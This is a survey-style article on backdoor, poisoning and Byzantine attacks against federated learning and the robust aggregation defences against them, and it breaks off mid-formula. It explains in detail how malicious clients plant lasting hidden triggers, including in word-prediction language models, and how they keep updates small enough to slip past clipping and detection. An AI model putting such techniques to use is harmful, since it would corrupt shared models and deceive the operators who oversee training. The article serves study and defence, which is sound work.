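# Backdoor, poisoning and Byzantine attacks on federated learning: the defences and what each one trusts

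## How federated learning works and what the server has to trust

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed text are often too private or too bulky to upload. Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice recogniser, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*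 (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

Because federated learning keeps the clients' data private, the server cannot check an update against the data behind it. The server receives a long list of numbers whether the client is honest, its owner is malicious, or someone has tampered with its data or software. Attackers can use this to make the shared model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. Every defence has the server rely on something in place of the data, and the defences differ mainly in what that is.

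### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues divide a typical round into five steps:

1. Client selection: the server samples clients from those that meet its conditions. A phone, for instance, may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Broadcast: the selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Client computation: each client runs the program on its own data and arrives at an update.
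4. Aggregation: the server collects and combines the updates, and may drop clients that take too long.
5. Model update: the server applies the combined update to the shared model.

The formula by which the server combines the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard rule, federated averaging (FedAvg), is a weighted mean. Write wₜ for the model's parameters at the start of round t, nₖ for the number of training examples that client k holds, n for the total number of examples across the clients in the round, and Δₖ for client k's update. Then

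wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the clients' locally trained models instead of their updates. The two forms give the same result because the weights nₖ/n add up to one. The weights come from the training goal of minimising the average loss over all clients' examples: f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w), where Fₖ is the average loss on client k's data.

A client produces its update by taking a small batch b of its examples, moving the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeating. Each step is w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and η sets the size of the step. If every client took exactly one step on its whole dataset, the weighted mean would be one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. FedAvg clients usually take many steps before they report, which cut the number of communication rounds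 by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. In FedAvg every client in a round starts from the same wₜ, which is why averaging their models usually produces a useful one.

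A model with a single parameter, currently at 2.0, is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.06 |

The contributions sum to +0.04, so the new value is 2.04. Suppose that A is malicious and wants the parameter to be 5.0. B's and C's contributions happen to cancel out, so A only has to send +30, which its weight of 0.1 turns into +3. The client with the least data has then set the parameter alone. Adding a thousand honest clients would not help much, because A could send a larger number and the formula has no limit on the size of an update.

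A can also lie about how much data it has, because the server usually relies on each client to report nₖ. If A claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight rises to 0.91, and its unremarkable update of +0.4 moves the parameter by 0.364 instead of 0.04.

McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates as one of the practical issues a deployed system must handle, but leave it outside the scope of their work. They discuss trust only in the other direction, noting that clients still need some trust in the server that coordinates the training.

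### Many phones or a few hospitals

The damage one bad client can do depends on who the clients are. Researchers distinguish cross-device learning, with huge numbers of small devices, from cross-silo learning, with a modest number of organisations. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Phones and other small devices | Hospitals, banks, companies |
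| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | About 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all of them |
| How often a client takes part | Probably once per model | Potentially every round |
| Identity | The server cannot address a client individually | The server knows each client |
| Reliability | 5% or more of the clients in a round drop out | Clients are almost always available |

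If 1,000 phones from a population of 10 million take part in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has roughly a one-in-ten chance of taking part even once. The server cannot build up a record of its behaviour, and an attacker who holds only that phone gets one or two chances to attack at most. Among ten hospitals, by contrast, one malicious client makes up a tenth of every round and can adjust its attack as it sees how the shared model responds, though the server can at least identify each hospital. Motives also differ between the two settings. Avent and colleagues point out that the members of a cross-silo group may be business competitors.

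In both settings, the clients' data differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. Avent and colleagues describe several sources of it. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. Some labels are common in one place and absent in another, such as kangaroos, which are found only in Australia and zoos. The same label can cover different-looking inputs, such as parked cars, which are covered in snow in winter only in some regions. Two people may want different answers to the same input, as when a keyboard suggests the next word. Clients also hold very unequal amounts of data, and phones that train only while charging at night join at different times depending on their time zone. Most experiments imitate just one of these effects, by splitting an existing dataset by label, and Avent and colleagues regard the make-up of real federated data as an open question.

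Heterogeneity matters for security because it makes honest updates disagree. In the example, client C pulled the parameter down while A and B pushed it up. C could be an attacker, or it could be the only client with photographs from Australia. If every client's data were a random sample from one common pool, each Fₖ would match f on average, and an update far from the others would be good evidence that something was wrong. Federated data are not guaranteed to be sampled this way. McMahan and colleagues allow for a client's Fₖ to be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f, and such a client can still be honest.

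### What attackers want, do and know

Attacks on the training differ in their aim, in the means the attacker uses, and in what the attacker knows.

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack aims to change its output only on chosen inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which a feature of the input, called the trigger, causes the false output. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model classifies green cars with the mark as birds and treats other images normally. The trigger can also be a natural feature. If the attacker teaches the model that all green cars are birds, the colour is part of the trigger, and nobody has to alter later images to activate the backdoor.

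Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, whereas *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) counts backdoors as one kind of targeted attack. The second usage is more helpful, since an attacker might target a single loan application and need no trigger that works on others.

Khan and colleagues also call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect fewer inputs. Targeted attacks do reduce accuracy less, but lost accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers can usually detect a general degradation of a model by monitoring its standard performance figures. This monitoring can miss a well-made backdoor, which barely changes those figures.

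In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and can send any numbers. Data poisoning reaches the server only through the client's update, and a model poisoner could send that same update directly, so Avent and colleagues class data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result showing this. They also expect that far more clients could be vulnerable to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones.

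The usual categories of attacker knowledge fit federated learning only loosely. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model, and gray-box when the attacker's knowledge falls in between. In federated learning, the server sends the model to every client it selects, so an attacker inside the system has the current parameters, or those from an earlier round if the server has not selected its clients recently. The attacker may not see the other clients' updates or know the server's aggregation rule. In their experiments, Khan and colleagues always assume that the attacker knows the rule, and they vary whether it also sees the honest updates. It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows the rule, because such an attacker can design an adaptive attack,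 one that takes account of the defence in use. How often the malicious clients take part and whether they coordinate, within a round or across rounds, also matter.

The terms "Byzantine", "poisoning" and "backdoor" can overlap because they describe different things. "Byzantine" comes from research on distributed computing and describes a client that may send anything, through fault or malice. "Poisoning" describes how an attack is carried out, and "backdoor" describes what it is meant to achieve. All three terms apply when a compromised hospital computer alters its update to plant a trigger, but each can also apply without the others. A phone with failing memory that sends random numbers is Byzantine, though nobody has poisoned anything. A client that swaps labels to reduce accuracy is poisoning the model without leaving a backdoor in it. Someone who tampers with the training code can insert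 a backdoor without corrupting any client's data or update.

Confusing these terms can make a defence seem to protect against backdoors when it doesn't. Theorems about Byzantine-robust learning typically guarantee that training still produces a model with low average error. If the trigger occurs in one input out of ten thousand, the backdoor barely changes that average, so the guarantee can hold while the backdoor works. Avent and colleagues treat Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted attacks, and report that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones.

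### What the server could rely on

Surveys of the field often use the word "trust" but seldom define it. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses "trusted AI" as a heading for the privacy and security of distributed learning as a whole. It sorts systems by whether participants share data, models, extracted knowledge or only results, and places federated learning under shared models. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) lists "AI trust" among its keywords. Used this way, the phrase names a research area without specifying whom a server operator should trust, or for what.

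The conditions that defences need in order to work fall into five groups.

- An honest majority. The server replaces the mean with a rule that a minority of extreme values cannot move far (robust aggregation). Malicious clients then have to be a minority of those in the round, and honest updates have to lie reasonably close together.
- A detector. The server scores the updates or the clients and throws out the suspicious ones, which helps only if malicious updates differ from honest ones in whatever the detector measures.
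- Reference data. The server, or a group of validators it trusts, keeps a small clean dataset and judges updates against it. Someone has to obtain that dataset without collecting the clients' data, and it has to resemble what the clients hold.
- A limit on influence. With norm clipping, for example, the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a set bound. It need not decide who is honest. It does need the malicious clients to be few enough that their shrunken updates do not add up to much.
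- Proofs or hardware. Clients show, by cryptography or by means of a protected chip, that they computed the update as instructed. The server now relies on the proof system or on the chip's manufacturer, and a client that trains correctly on poisoned data can still pass.

Khan and colleagues sort defences differently, by how the server processes updates, at what stage it acts, and what it knows. The last criterion bears directly on trust, because some defences require the server to hold a small dataset of its own, and many require it to see each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, rules out most defences that need to see individual updates.

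The damage an attack does depends mostly on its aim. Vassilev and colleagues call it an availability breakdown when an attacker stops others from getting reliable service from a system, and an integrity violation when the attacker makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. Untargeted poisoning causes an availability breakdown, since a model that is wrong too often is useless, and targeted attacks and backdoors cause integrity violations.

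Their third category is privacy. For defending federated learning, accountability, the ability to establish afterwards which client sent a harmful update, also deserves a place beside the first two. The original design gave this up deliberately. McMahan and colleagues note that averaging does not require knowing where an update came from, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor, and they recommend that updates be short-lived. Both choices help privacy, but they also mean that an operator who discovers a backdoor months later may be unable to find out who planted it. Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients, make tracing harder still.

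### What official texts ask for

In the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2), which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues write that most federated learning defences try to identify malicious updates and exclude them when the server aggregates, but that motivated attackers can get round these defences by designing attacks that meet the defence's constraints. They add that clipping, combined with noise added for privacy, helps to some extent but usually reduces accuracy and does not solve the problem completely. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which they say depends on the application.

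Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data and model poisoning among the attacks they must guard against. The duty does not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk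 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A group of banks that trains a credit model together would have until December 2027, and hospitals with a federated diagnostic device until August 2028.

The wording of Article 15 fits federated learning imperfectly. Paragraph 5, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but a malicious client is normally an authorised participant. The paragraph also defines model poisoning as manipulating pre-trained components used in training, whereas a federated client manipulates an update during training. Its definition of data poisoning, manipulating the training data set, applies easily. A regulator might well read the general duty of cybersecurity broadly enough to cover a corrupted update, but the definition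 of model poisoning was evidently written for a different supply chain.

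## How malicious clients corrupt the shared model

The simplest attacks on federated learning only try to make the model worse. Label flipping poisons the training data by swapping labels, for instance marking cats as dogs. In sign flipping, the client trains on good data but reverses the sign of its update, which pushes the model away from what it would learn from that data. A client can also skip training and send random noise. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues note in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that early work on Byzantine-robust learning used clients that sent random or negated weights as its test case.

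The harm these attacks do depends on the size of the malicious update. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and nine honest ones each send +0.1 for some parameter.

| The tenth client sends | Mean of the ten | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 (honest) | +0.10 | Normal |
| −0.1 (sign flipped) | +0.08 | A fifth slower |
| −0.9 (flipped, 9 times as large) | 0 | None: the model stands still |
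| −10 (flipped, 100 times as large) | −0.91 | The model moves backwards, nine times as fast as it should advance |

More generally, if f of m clients flip their updates and multiply them by c, the mean is the honest value times (m − f − cf)/m. This is negative when c exceeds (m − f)/f, so one client among a thousand needs a factor of just over 999. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that even a tiny share of bad values can move it arbitrarily far. The median of the ten values in the table is +0.1 in every row, and robust aggregation is based on this resistance to extreme values.

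Label flipping is usually weaker than a scaled sign flip. Its updates come from ordinary training, so their size stays closer to normal, and the attacker needs many clients to do much damage. Noise of normal size is weaker still, because it has no consistent direction and largely cancels out over many rounds. Later untargeted attacks shape the update to get past a particular aggregation rule. Unlike backdoors, all of these attacks lower the model's accuracy if they work, which the operator can measure.

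### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried to plant a backdoor by having a malicious client train on a mixture of correctly labelled and backdoored examples and send in the result. Averaging cancelled most of the client's contribution, and the rest quickly disappeared from the shared model. They then developed model replacement, in which the client enlarges its update by exactly as much as averaging will shrink it.

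Let X be the model the attacker wants, which handles ordinary inputs well and also contains the backdoor. Let the malicious client a hold nₐ of the n examples in the round. It sends

Δₐ = (n / nₐ)(X − wₜ)

The server multiplies this by the client's weight, nₐ/n, and the two factors cancel. The new shared model is

wₜ₊₁ = X + Σₖ≠ₐ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

The sum on the right is what the honest clients contribute. Late in training, their updates reflect quirks in each client's data and mostly cancel out, so the shared model ends up very close to X. Early in training, the honest updates make large changes in similar directions, which overwrite the backdoor. In a word-prediction test of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

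Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 clients. The attacker taught the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. The second was word prediction, using a model trained on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users, each acting as a client. The attacker wanted this model to finish a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The scaling factor was 100 in both cases. For word prediction, this offset an average over 100 clients. For the photographs, only 10 clients took part in each round, but the server moved the model a tenth of the way towards their average.

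One malicious client in one round was enough to raise the model's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100%. That accuracy then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning alone did not work in a single round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients in the photograph task worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, 8 clients out of 80,000 were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning would have needed to match this. Its introduction gives 400 clients, or 0.5%, but its results section gives 2.5%.

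The photograph task favoured the attacker. Only the malicious clients had training images with the trigger, so no honest client could correct the false label, and the test used rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, responded with experiments in which honest clients also held correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. According to *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), they found that clipping large updates and adding a little noise could largely stop model replacement. The scaling that lets the backdoor survive averaging also makes the update unusually long. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated this and showed that an attacker can add a penalty to its training objective to make its update look less unusual, but a cap on length still restricts how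 much one client can do in one round.

### Dividing the trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can divide the attack among them. In *DBA*, short for "distributed backdoor attack", Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) split a trigger made of four small bars among four malicious clients. Each client trained on images that carried only its own bar. The attacker later used the complete pattern, which had never appeared in any client's training data.

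They reported that, on loan records and three image datasets, the divided trigger worked better and lasted longer than the whole pattern used by a single attacker. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the four clients planted their pieces one after another, and the single attacker planted the whole pattern once. Fifty rounds later, the pattern still succeeded on 89% of images in the divided attack, against 21% for the single attacker. DBA became a standard test for defences.

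*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) identified a flaw in the comparison. Xie and colleagues had matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of attackers, so the divided attack used four malicious updates while the undivided attack used one. Lian and colleagues added a case in which four attackers all use the whole trigger, and carried out 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate every time, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

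Lian and colleagues also repeated the original type of experiment on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds of honest training, four attackers with one piece of the trigger each kept 8.5 points more attack success than one attacker who had poisoned the model once, which agrees with the original finding. Four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more. A single attacker who poisoned the model four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore came from poisoning the model four times. Lian and colleagues note that the benchmark *BackFed* (2025) had already found the divided trigger weaker when both attacks controlled the same share of clients.

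Dividing the trigger helped the attack when the pieces sat in the four corners of the image instead of close together. It also changed what the model learned. Models trained on pieces responded to the best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full pattern, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. The attack leaves several partly working triggers behind, and a defence that disables the full pattern might leave some of them active. Lian and colleagues looked at fifteen papers that had used DBA as a test, and none had checked the individual pieces. Their own experiments cover only small image patches and federated averaging, so the results may not hold for text or other kinds of trigger.

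### Choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have

Model replacement works by outweighing the honest clients' updates. Wang and colleagues instead looked for inputs on which those updates would do little to counter the attack. They called these inputs edge cases. Edge cases belong to the task, and a model would normally get them right, but they hardly ever appear in training or test data. Formally, every input x in such a set has probability P(x) ≤ p, for some small p > 0. They excluded p = 0 because inputs from entirely outside the normal range are easier to detect.

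Some backdoor triggers occur naturally. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The dataset contains many planes but none in Southwest's colours. In another experiment, the attacker labelled sevens written by Swedish priests in old church records as ones. For text, the attacker labelled favourable tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

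These backdoors succeeded when attackers controlled 0.5% to 1% of the clients. Some of the malicious clients only trained normally on poisoned data, the method that had failed for Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of inputs and tested this by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with the correct labels. The backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of these examples, though it remained fairly strong when they held half.

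They also proved a theorem connecting backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model. If changes of size ε are enough to fool a network on N chosen inputs, then changing one layer's parameters by at most ε√N/ρ is enough to plant a backdoor for those inputs, where ρ measures how distinctly that layer represents the examples. Since nobody knows how to eliminate adversarial examples, the theorem suggests that nobody can rule out backdoors either. However, it requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples to fit, which is demanding for a large dataset.

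Unlike an attack on common inputs, an edge-case backdoor affects few people, but they may all belong to the same small group, such as people who wear a particular traditional dress or have an unfamiliar style of handwriting.

### Making a backdoor outlast the attacker

Honest clients keep training after the attacker leaves, and their updates gradually erase a backdoor. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explained this with a backdoor that depends on a single parameter. Any honest update that changes that parameter may erase the backdoor, so its chance of surviving falls with every round. If each round has a 5% chance of erasing it, its chance of surviving drops below one half after 14 rounds. At 1% per round, this takes 69 rounds.

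Neurotoxin lowers that chance by building the backdoor from parameters that honest clients seldom change, rather than by exploiting rare data as edge-case attacks do. Most of the change in a typical round falls on a small number of parameters. The server sends out the new model each round, so the attacker can see which ones they are and avoid them.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it still worked more than half the time after the attacker left. On a Reddit word predictor, a three-word trigger lasted 123 rounds instead of 78. A trigger of one common word, which honest clients' typing would normally overwrite, lasted 122 rounds instead of 32. In a test with 100 clients per round, 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious, and the backdoor lasted 154 rounds instead of 56. The server clipped long updates in all these experiments.

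Until then most attackers had picked a trigger in advance and worked on the update. Another group of attacks adjusts the trigger itself. An attacker can easily find a pattern that works on its own copy of the model, but the pattern often stops working once the server has averaged that copy with the honest ones. A3FL, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced in *A3FL* (2023), deals with this by preparing for the worst. The attacker takes a copy of the shared model and trains it to ignore the trigger, as a server that knew the trigger might do. It then looks for a trigger δ that fools both the current model w and this resistant copy w′, by minimising the average over its data of

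ℓ(x ⊕ δ, y*; w) + λ ℓ(x ⊕ δ, y*; w′)

where x ⊕ δ is an input with the trigger added, y* is the output the attacker wants, ℓ is the loss and λ sets how much the resistant copy counts. A trigger that survives deliberate unlearning should also survive the accidental unlearning that honest training brings about.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round. With one malicious client and a server that clipped updates, A3FL had an attack success rate of 99.75%, while the best of four earlier attacks, including DBA and Neurotoxin, reached 13.9%. With five malicious clients, the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time 1,000 rounds after the attack had ended, which went against the common view that backdoors in federated learning fade quickly. But A3FL's trigger is a small square of pixels that the attacker must add to every image, so the attack is useless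 to someone who cannot alter the model's inputs.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *IBA* ("irreversible backdoor attack", 2023). Their attacker learns a trigger that people can hardly see and plants the backdoor gradually, mainly in parameters that the main task seldom updates. They reported high success rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and a backdoor that lasted longer than those of other attacks.

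### Triggers that belong in the scene

Patches in the corner of an image are convenient for experiments but look out of place. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, March 2026) presents SABLE, an attack triggered by objects that could plausibly be in the scene. In a task that sorts portraits by hair colour, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and the attack aimed to make the model label anyone wearing them as black-haired. In a traffic-sign task, a small blue cap above a stop sign made the model misclassify the sign.

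The attacker used an image-editing model to add the trigger object to existing photographs, so each picture was available with and without it. A SABLE client trains on both versions. Its objective rewards correct answers on the clean version and the attacker's answer on the edited one, and pushes the network's internal representations of the two apart. The objective also penalises distance from the current shared model, to make the update harder to detect. Like Neurotoxin, SABLE avoids changing the most important parameters.

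With plain federated averaging, SABLE's sunglasses trigger worked 81% of the time on one network and 92% on another, and its cap trigger worked every time. A simpler attack with the same triggers reached 77%, 92% and 97%. The natural triggers were therefore not hard to plant, and SABLE's more elaborate training mattered mostly when the server used certain robust aggregation rules.

Two of the eight clients were malicious in these experiments, and all eight took part in every round. That is a far larger malicious share than in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. It is plausible for a consortium in which two hospitals have been compromised, but unlikely for a network of phones. Herath and colleagues also tested the triggers on edited photographs. They argue that a real cap on a real stop sign would have the same effect, but these experiments do not show it.

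### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Even a backdoor that works every time lowers a model's test accuracy by at most the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 30 green cars among its 60,000 images, so classifying all of them as birds would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. It has no Southwest planes, so classifying those as trucks would not lower accuracy.

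Planting a backdoor seldom causes noticeable damage to the model's other abilities. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors at once in a word predictor, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, which was small compared with its usual fluctuation. On CIFAR-10, A3FL lowered accuracy by at most 0.28 points across twelve aggregation rules and defences. In the traffic-sign task of Herath and colleagues, the model with the backdoor was slightly more accurate on clean images (97.4%) than a model trained by the six honest clients alone (96.8%). They suggest that the malicious clients' clean data helped.

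Bagdasaryan and colleagues trace the problem to the size of modern networks. A large network can learn other behaviour besides its task, and the usual measures cover only the task. An operator could test for a particular trigger, such as green cars or blue caps, but would have to think of it first. Wang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network gives the correct answer on every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. This result concerns the worst case and leaves open whether a defender can find the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

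### Why small doses are harder to notice

A simple model shows how an attacker can avoid sending a conspicuous update. Suppose that m clients take part in each round and one of them is always malicious. Its update pushes the model towards the backdoor by an amount s, which averaging reduces to s/m. Honest training then undoes a fraction r of whatever backdoor has built up. The strength B of the backdoor changes from round to round as

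Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)Bₜ + s/m

and levels off at s/(mr). Take ten clients and a backdoor that needs a strength of 2 to work. An attacker who strikes once must send a push of 20. If honest training undoes 5% per round, a push of 1 in every round eventually has the same effect, and it gets nine-tenths of the way in 45 rounds. If honest training undoes half of the backdoor each round, the same small push never gets beyond 0.2.

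Real networks are less tidy than this model, but it helps explain why the later attacks succeeded with small updates. Rare inputs and little-used parameters both reduce r, the rate at which honest clients repair the damage. Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to once in a hundred. Less frequent attacks took longer, but the backdoor still built up if training continued long enough.

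If honest updates have a length of about 1, a server can use a simple rule to reject or shrink a malicious update of length 20. But a malicious update of length 1 is within the normal range, particularly when the clients' data differ, so no single round looks suspicious. To notice an attack spread over many rounds, the server would have to combine weak evidence from dozens of them without knowing which direction in the model's parameters to watch. In cross-device learning, it often cannot tell which updates came from the same phone.

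The slow method requires the attacker to be selected for many training rounds, so it suits a compromised hospital better than a single phone. An attacker with one phone has to send a large update or control many other phones as well.

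## Relying on an honest majority: robust aggregation

Averaging gives every client unlimited influence, so the most direct defence is to replace the mean with a robust aggregation rule, such as the median. This defence relies on most of the clients in a round being honest, but the server doesn't have to identify which ones are.

The main attraction of robust aggregation is that a theorem about a robust rule covers anything the Byzantine clients might send, whereas a detector can miss an attack that its designers did not foresee. Such theorems usually hold even if the attackers collude, know the rule and see every honest update before choosing their own. The server needs no data of its own and no assumptions about what an attack looks like.

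Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can cancel out the others' contributions and set the result to whatever it wants. The way the server combines the updates therefore has to depend on their values. It also requires an honest majority, because if half the clients send +1 and the other half send −1, the server cannot use any formula to tell which half is honest.

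### Five rules and a worked example

Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 for some parameter, and an attacker sends −10. The honest mean is 0.975, but the mean of all five values is −1.22, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which here is 0.9. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but it drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.9.

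The geometric median treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and finds the point z that minimises the sum of the distances to all the updates, Σᵢ ‖z − Δᵢ‖. Squaring the distances would give the mean instead. Because they are not squared, a distant update pulls z no harder than a near one. For a single parameter the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is again 0.9.

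Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which picks one update and discards the others. They first considered picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that rule. In the example, a second attacker could send −1.22, the mean of the other five values. This would also be the mean of all six, and the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server would pick it. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With m clients, of which at most f are Byzantine, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. With five clients and one assumed attacker, each score uses the two nearest neighbours.

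| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 0.8 (or 1.2) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −10 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 116.64 + 118.81 = 235.45 |

Krum picks 0.9. (Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.)

Krum can miss a large change to a single parameter because it measures the distance between whole updates. In a model with many parameters, small differences add up, so even honest updates are far apart. If honest clients typically differ by σ in each of a million parameters, their updates differ by roughly 1,000σ in total. An attacker can copy an honest update, change one parameter by several hundred σ, and still look ordinary. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability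 of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that the change an attacker can hide this way grows with the number of parameters, and built an attack that exploits it. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves a related result that any rule that returns one of the received updates unchanged fails a stricter definition of resilience, which applies to each parameter.

El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which has two stages. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update from the pool to a selected set, until the set holds m − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the m − 4f selected values closest to their median. The first stage filters out updates that are far from the others overall, and the second filters out extreme values of single parameters. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so the five in the example are too few. With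 seven clients and one attacker, it would select five updates and average three values for each parameter.

In their basic form, all five rules count every client once, however much data it claims to have. A client therefore can't gain influence by lying about how much data it has, but it can gain a lot by posing as several clients.

### How many attackers the rules tolerate

| Rule | Limit on Byzantine clients (f of m) | Most among 100 clients | Does the server have to set f? |
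|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < m/2 | 49 | No |
| Trimmed mean | f < m/2 | 49 | Yes, to know how many values to drop |
| Geometric median | f < m/2 | 49 | No |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < m | 48 | Yes |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ m | 24 | Yes |

Beyond these limits, attackers can move the result of the first three rules arbitrarily far. The theorems about training need further conditions.

The limits apply to each round, not to the whole population of clients. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, the number of attackers in the round will exceed Krum's limit of three about 12% of the time and Bulyan's limit of one about 62% of the time. Larger rounds make this much rarer.

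### What the theorems assume and guarantee

The theorem about Krum concerns clients that each send one gradient per round, computed on data drawn independently from the same distribution. Let g be the true gradient, d the number of parameters and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter of an honest gradient, so that the noise has a typical length of √d σ. The theorem requires

η √d σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 [ m − f + (f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1)) / (m − 2f − 2) ]

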